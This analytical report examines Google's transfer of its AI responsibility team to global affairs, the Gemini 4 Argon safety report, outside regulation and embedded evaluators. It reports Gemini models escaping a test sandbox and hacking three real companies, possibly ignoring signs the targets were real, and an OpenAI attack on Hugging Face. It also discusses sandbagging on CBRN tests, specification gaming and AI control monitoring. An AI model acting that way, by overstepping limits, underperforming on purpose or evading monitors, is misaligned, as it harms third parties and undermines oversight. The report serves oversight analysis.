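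Google announced Carbon on 28 October and made it generally available on 10 November, four weeks after Argon, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). The first announcement, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), called it Google's strongest model and singled out its cybersecurity skills and its ability to work on long tasks. Both matter for safety. A model that can work for longer is more likely to finish a multi-stage attack, which Gemini 3 Pro failed to do.

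Google describes Carbon as more capable than Argon, at least for cyber, so the framework may have required a new full assessment. Carbon is therefore a good test of whether evaluators can keep up after the move. If Google relied mainly on Argon's results to clear Carbon, as it relied on 3.1 Pro's results for several smaller models, the four-week gap could plausibly explain why.

The transfer did not visibly slow the publication of model cards. Google DeepMind published or updated five cards for Gemini models in July and August, and five between 1 September and 5 November, a period four days longer. Some of these cards cover image and audio models, for which the CBRN tests matter less, and the dates do not distinguish new cards from revised ones. The list for the second period has no card for Carbon, which Google had not yet released to the public.

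### The safety report on Argon

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, compared with about 25 for Gemini 3 Pro. Its scope is also wider. Before the framework's domains, it covers how Google trained the model, the safeguards that operate during use, the monitoring of accounts after launch, and special access for trusted users. The report is dated only October 2026, so Google published it at most 18 days after the general release, and perhaps on the same day.

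The table compares the two reports, using the Argon report's table of contents. The last column gives the strongest conclusion about the transfer that each difference supports.

| Subject | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | Could the transfer explain the difference? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBRN | About 3 pages | 12 pages, with separate sections on the critical and tracked levels | Partly, but tracked levels date from April |
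| Cyber | About 3 pages | 7 pages | Unclear, because the team's role in cyber tests is unknown |
| Harmful manipulation | About 3 pages | 15 pages | Possibly, if the team's psychologists run these tests |
| Machine-learning research and misalignment | About 6 pages | At least 30 pages, under "loss of control" | Probably not, as neither is in the team's known remit |
| External testing | Results in every domain | Separate sections for CBRN, cyber and manipulation | Unclear |
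| Model card | Launch day | Day of general release | No change to explain |

Page counts don't measure how frank Google was, since a policy executive could hide an awkward result in a long report as easily as in a short one. Still, staff feared that global affairs would cut back the team's findings, and the two subjects closest to the team's work, CBRN and the effects of chatbots on people, take up four or five times as much space as before. That is mild evidence against the fear. It would be stronger if the team had been in global affairs for longer. Argon came out less than six weeks after the move, and Google usually tests several versions of a model during development, so the evaluators had probably designed many of the tests before they left Google DeepMind.

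#### CBRN

The CBRN part of the Argon report opens with the attack scenarios, followed by about five pages on the critical capability level and one on the tracked level. Covering the tracked level separately is useful because the model card for 3.7 Flash did not explain how Google had ruled it out. Google DeepMind had introduced tracked levels more than four months before the team moved, so the transfer did not cause this addition.

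Tests with fixed questions now come after the assessment of both levels, under the heading "Additional static evaluations". In Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro, multiple-choice quizzes came first. If the new order reflects how much weight Google gives each method, it is an improvement, because a quiz can't measure uplift.

A short section also covers whether Argon recognised the CBRN tests and deliberately did badly in them. Google had looked for this in Gemini 3 Pro's transcripts, but treated it as part of misalignment. Including it in the CBRN assessment makes sense, because a model that hides its knowledge of pathogens could make a dangerous release look safe. It also requires the CBRN testers to work with people who study deception. According to the short digest in Daily News, the teams that work on model behaviour stayed in the laboratory, so the two groups now have to work together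 across organisations.

#### Safeguards

Google devotes eight pages to whether Argon's safeguards against misuse work. In the CBRN and cyber sections of the Gemini 3 Pro report, it mostly promised to keep such safeguards in place. For Argon, it assesses the safeguards' coverage in both domains, how well they resist jailbreaks, and how serious a successful jailbreak would be. The jailbreak sections cover cyberattacks and chemical and biological harm, but their headings omit radiological and nuclear risks.

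This attention to safeguards does not show that Argon had reached a critical capability level, because Google also added protections to Deep Think and 3.7 Flash, which it placed below that level. The results also don't cover misuse by the cybersecurity partners, who had a version without the cyber guardrails. A separate section on access covers trusted users and includes a scheme called the Fairwind Program.

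#### Loss of control

The part on losing control of AI systems has expanded the most. Google used to assess machine-learning research and misalignment separately, and it called its approach to misalignment exploratory. It now assesses them together, presumably because a model that does much of a laboratory's research has more chances to undermine it.

Two of the findings on research, both given as headings, are that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that AI is automating some components of the work while humans remain involved. The first, if correct, rules out the critical level for acceleration. The second does less to rule out the automation level, because a model could replace a whole team while people remained involved in research elsewhere at Google.

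For Gemini 3 Pro, Google based its conclusion on RE-Bench scores. The new section is called a "holistic assessment", which suggests that Google also considered how its own researchers use the model. Such evidence is more realistic than a benchmark, but it is available only to people who can observe or question those researchers, so a team outside the laboratory would be at a serious disadvantage. However, King's team is not known to do this work, and if the laboratory's own staff do it, the transfer would have made little difference.

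Google also assesses Argon's alignment, including cheating, overreach and specification gaming, in which a model meets the literal terms of a task while defeating its purpose. This partly fills the gap the Future of Life Institute found in Google's misalignment tests, because tests for cheating show whether a model tends to misbehave when it gets the chance.

One of Google's protections is to monitor the model and block harmful actions. In the report this comes under "AI control", a term for measures meant to work even if a model can't be trusted. Monitoring is easier if people can read a model's reasoning. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind found that 99.98% of the transcripts it checked were comprehensible and 99.85% were informative about the model's output. If these figures fell sharply in later models, an evaluator who relied on reading transcripts could miss the kind of behaviour the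 new alignment tests are meant to find.

External testing for loss-of-control risks may have narrowed. Outside groups tested Gemini 3 Pro for both sabotage of AI research and deception, and their most worrying finding concerned deception. The Argon report has separate sections on external testing for CBRN, cyber and manipulation, but not for the loss-of-control levels. Outside work on deception may be covered in the general section on external tests or in the alignment assessment, so the missing section alone does not show that Google used outside testers less.

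### The three intrusions

Around 18 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that Gemini models had broken into three companies' systems. Google confirmed the details, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026). The security firm Irregular had been testing the models in May with a capture-the-flag exercise that was meant to involve only simulated targets, but a faulty set-up let them reach the open internet and get into real servers. The models reportedly took no information.

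*Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) attributes the incident to a misconfiguration by Google's testing partner. That explains how the models got out, but it doesn't fully explain why they attacked what they found, because a model that checked whether a target belonged to the exercise might have stopped. A tester would want to know whether Gemini ignored evidence that the servers were real, which would be closer to overreach than to a simple mistake.

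The intrusions also show that Gemini can hack systems outside a simulation, but not that it had reached the critical capability level for cyber. The three companies may have had weak defences, and entering a server is only one stage of a damaging attack.

Irregular, an outside firm, ran the tests. The AI responsibility team might have commissioned them, reviewed the results or had nothing to do with them. DIGITIMES's account of the transfer suggested that the team had some part in finding cyber threats, but that isn't enough to connect the team to Irregular's work.

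Google's handling of the news is more relevant to the argument about the transfer. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, notes that Google had been one of the few AI laboratories with no such lapse on record. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accuses Google in its headline of keeping the hacks quiet for months. The Journal's story appeared 110 to 140 days after the tests, depending on when in May they took place. In that time Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash. Blueprint for Free Speech's article on the transfer listed recent break-ins by AI models, but none involved Google, only because Gemini's were not yet public.

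There can be good reasons to delay disclosure, such as giving the affected companies time to secure their systems. But only about the last two weeks of the delay came after the transfer. Before that, the evaluators were in Google DeepMind, and Google still did not disclose promptly. This weakens the argument that keeping them there would have kept the public well informed. It also doesn't support the hope that global affairs would be more open, since a newspaper reported the story before Google did.

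The incident revealed that Irregular tests Gemini. thezvi had criticised Google for not naming the outside groups that tested Gemini 3 Pro, partly because readers could not judge whether to trust them. It is unclear whether Irregular was one of those groups.

### King's team and the laboratory it left

On the day of Argon's general release, Google published Dragan and Popa's (2026) account of the model's safety work, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Anca Dragan had written the September 2025 announcement of the revised framework with King and Four Flynn, and Raluca Ada Popa had introduced the cyber defence model in July with Flynn. King's absence from the new byline could mean that she had a smaller role in presenting frontier safety after she left the laboratory. It could equally reflect the subject, since Google filed the post under safety and security, and a byline does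 not show who ran the tests.

Outsiders can learn little about King's authority from Argon's release. Someone had to accept the remaining risk before the launch, but version 3.1 of the framework assigns that decision to an unnamed governance function. The launch could have gone ahead whether King had a strong voice in the decision, a weak one or none. To learn more, outsiders would need to know who took part and whether anyone objected.

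Kareem Ayoub, Google DeepMind's vice-president of AI technical strategy, spoke about governance at a conference in Amsterdam on 23 September. He said that companies may be unable to govern an AI system fully but can build a "deterministic governance perimeter" around it (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Ayoub says companies can fence AI in, like banks did*). His example was banks in the late 1980s and early 1990s, which put trading algorithms inside fixed rules that they could check. He described the Frontier Safety Framework as part of the answer for AI.

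The framework is much less fixed than those rules. A bank can program a limit that stops an algorithm from trading once its losses reach a set amount, whereas Google can move its alert thresholds and leaves the final decision to people. Some judgement is unavoidable when nobody can measure the danger precisely, but it makes the framework's reliability depend on the people who maintain it.

Ayoub also faced questions about morale at Google DeepMind. The London employees who complained in November about limits on what they could say in public also worked there. Both episodes suggest continuing unease in the laboratory, but they are poor evidence of how the 90 people in King's team felt, since by then they worked for global affairs.

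## Checks on Google's evaluations from outside the company

No law specifies which executive Google's AI responsibility team must report to. The strictest rules are European, and on one point they favour the transfer, because they encourage companies to keep risk monitoring away from executives who run research or products. American state laws mainly make Google publish its own rules and follow them. Outside evaluators could do more than these laws to make up for what the team may have lost, but Google is not known to give any of them the access that Anthropic gives METR.

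### The EU's code of practice

Under the EU's AI Act, companies must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most advanced general-purpose models, which include helping people carry out CBRN attacks. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which Google has signed (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting of its safety and security chapter (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025).

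A company that signs must assign four responsibilities for managing risk. It may choose how to assign them, but the chapter includes a model arrangement that counts as sufficient. The last column below is an inference, because Google's public framework does not name the people responsible.

| Responsibility | Holder in the model arrangement | Closest match at Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight | A board committee or independent council | Unclear; the AGI Futures Council includes board members but only makes recommendations |
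| Ownership | Executives who run research or product development | Koray Kavukcuoglu |
| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | An executive who does not run research or product development | Possibly Kent Walker, since the transfer |
| Assurance | The head of internal audit or an equivalent | Alphabet's internal auditors, if they examine Gemini |

Walker could hold the monitoring role in this arrangement, but Kavukcuoglu could not, because he runs both research and Gemini. Google may already have given the role to someone outside the laboratory. If so, the transfer did not change Google's compliance, though it still moved the team in the direction the drafters wanted.

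The drafters were guarding against pressure from research and product development. They did not exclude executives who lobby, so the code does little to address the staff's main worry about global affairs. Its closest provision lists "sufficient independence" for risk staff as one example of a healthy risk culture. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published about two months after news of the transfer, identifies the allocation of responsibilities as the part of this commitment that most needs clarifying and offers companies a detailed checklist.

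The code is more useful on access and resources, because it requires a company's management to check that risk staff get enough people, money, information and computing power. Reports of Helen King's assurances to her team do not mention the budget.

The code also sets conditions for the people who run evaluations, whichever part of the company they work in. They need relevant expertise, such as a doctorate or three years' work in the field, and adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. That equals the four-week gap between the general releases of Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, so at that pace evaluators have to start on one model before the previous one is released.

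A company must use qualified independent evaluators unless the new model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or it has searched for evaluators and found none. Google's policy is less strict, and the company reported no new external tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro. It may have relied on an exemption or given the regulator more detail than it gave the public.

### Whether Google had to report the reorganisation

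A company that has signed the code must describe in its safety framework how it allocates responsibility for risk and keep that description up to date, but it does not have to report a reorganisation as such. Once it approves an update, it has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If Google had waited until January to approve an update, the five days would have started then.

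The duty therefore depends on how specific the description was. Moving the vice-president would have made the document out of date if Google had told the AI Office that a vice-president in Google DeepMind was responsible for monitoring CBRN risk, but not if it had written only that responsibilities were "clearly defined". Version 3.1 of the public framework was still current in late September, after the transfer, but the AI Office may have a fuller text because the code allows a company to publish a summary.

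A company must also reassess its framework if it has good reason to think that the framework, or its compliance with it, has been materially undermined. A change of manager probably wouldn't be such a reason, but losing many experienced testers could be.

### What the EU can enforce

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Alphabet's revenue was about $400 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be around $12 billion. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could also recall a model in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

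According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, days before the news of the transfer. It has few people to follow them up. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff to cover every company, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, while King's team alone has about 90.

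The AI Office therefore depends heavily on what companies tell it. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through it, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Under the code, companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. If the three intrusions by Gemini models in May were serious enough to count, Google should have told the AI Office long before the press reported them in September.

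For each new model covered by the chapter, Google has to give the AI Office a full report by the day of release. Only national security law can justify redactions, so policy executives could not remove a passage just because it was awkward, as they could from the public version. But Google still writes the report, and neither version would include a test that nobody ran. In some cases a company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version. The AI Office is therefore better able to punish a bad release than to settle a dispute between evaluators and developers two weeks before a launch.

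The Commission has also opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI companies. A member of King's team could use it to report that developers had withheld a model or that an executive had removed a finding. The channel may be the EU's most useful protection against interference inside Google, because it doesn't rely on the company's account.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the state's attorney general enforces it, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). Each violation can cost a company up to $1 million. Every year, large developers must publish a safety framework that documents their governance structures, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, though they may redact trade secrets and security details.

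They must also follow the framework they publish. The bill's digest, reproduced by CalMatters, refers to a duty to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" it. Breaking a promise in the Frontier Safety Framework can now be a breach of the law, although a rule that leaves the final decision to an unnamed governance function is hard to violate. The legal risk makes Google's promises more valuable but also gives the company a reason to make fewer of them.

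A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. The transfer did not by itself require a new version, since the framework does not mention the team.

SB 53 does not require third-party audits, although earlier proposals would have, according to Steptoe. Its only requirement on outside evaluation is that developers disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model.

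The protection for employees is stronger. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes safeguards for whistleblowers who tell regulators or their employer about dangers from catastrophic risk or about violations of the law. They cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which fits CBRN testers well. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly. This gives evaluators a legally required way to reach directors that Google's framework does not mention, although a quarterly report could arrive after the launch it concerns.

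The law covers only part of the team's work. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Evidence that a chatbot made lonely users more dependent on it would not qualify. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should deter an executive from reversing a test result but probably not from softening the wording. It is uncertain how far a California employment law would help staff in London.

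New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles California's SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Alphabet's revenue is about $3 million every four minutes, so bad publicity is likely to be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

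### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their staff do not depend on Google for promotion, and governments can draw on classified information about weapons that a company's biologists may lack. A reorganisation inside Google does not affect either advantage.

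The British institute depends on companies' cooperation because it has no legal power to demand access to a model. When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said it had given the institute early access. Google's framework report on Gemini 3 Pro did not name the outside testers, so readers cannot tell which findings, if any, were the institute's or whether Google changed the model in response.

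Officials have kept much of the American system secret. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so Google's part in it is unclear.

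American officials could probably delay a Gemini model if they objected to it, a power King's team is not known to have had in either organisation. But the public might never learn the reason for the delay. The government is also a Google customer, through the Pentagon agreement, and it may care more about hostile states than about a chatbot's effects on its users.

The transfer may have put the evaluators in the same organisation as the people who arrange these tests. That could help government testers get technical answers quickly. Policy executives could also end up deciding what Google's evaluators tell those testers.

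### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving staff from METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), six METR employees have this access, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can, however, require redactions.

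METR published its first report under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on 5 November 2026. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings relied on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they can't judge it for themselves.

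A British parliamentary committee then asked about the omissions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

OpenAI's terms are narrower. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators employee-level access. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive than the promise. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but praised the choice of partners and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily.

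According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine attempts to control them. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

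| Company | Outside evaluators | Access | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Six METR staff | Similar to an employee's | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact but not veto, and METR can disclose that it did |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Within an agreed scope | Assessors publish; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Google | Mostly unnamed groups | Unreleased models, on largely undisclosed terms | Google usually summarises the findings |

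Google is not publicly known to have outside evaluators working inside the company on terms like these. If Google left a finding out of its summaries of external tests, readers would not know.

In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing a nearly finished model is not enough. Some risks arise while a company is using the model internally, and others depend on the company's own procedures, which a tester given only the model can't see. Apollo sells this kind of expertise, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the attack on Hugging Face supports the argument because the models in that attack were still in development.

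The argument is weaker for the AI responsibility team's best-known work. A criminal who wants help with a pathogen will mostly use a released model, so a skilled outsider with a near-final version and enough time can test for that danger without working inside Google. Neither Apollo's project nor Transluce's is a CBRN evaluation. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, but Anthropic's other evaluators do not automatically get the employee-like access that METR has.

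Embedded evaluators would be more useful for checking the effects of the transfer. Someone with employee-like access could find out how long King's team waited for an unprotected model before and after September, compare the team's draft findings with the published ones, and ask whether developers still invited its members to meetings. The public would learn more from a report that the waiting time had doubled, even a heavily redacted one, than from another long document from Google.

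Google also did not sign the latest international pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, and neither did Meta, the United States or China, according to The Next Web. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google's absence suggests that it is reluctant to accept outside scrutiny, but signing would have added little to what the EU's code already requires of it.
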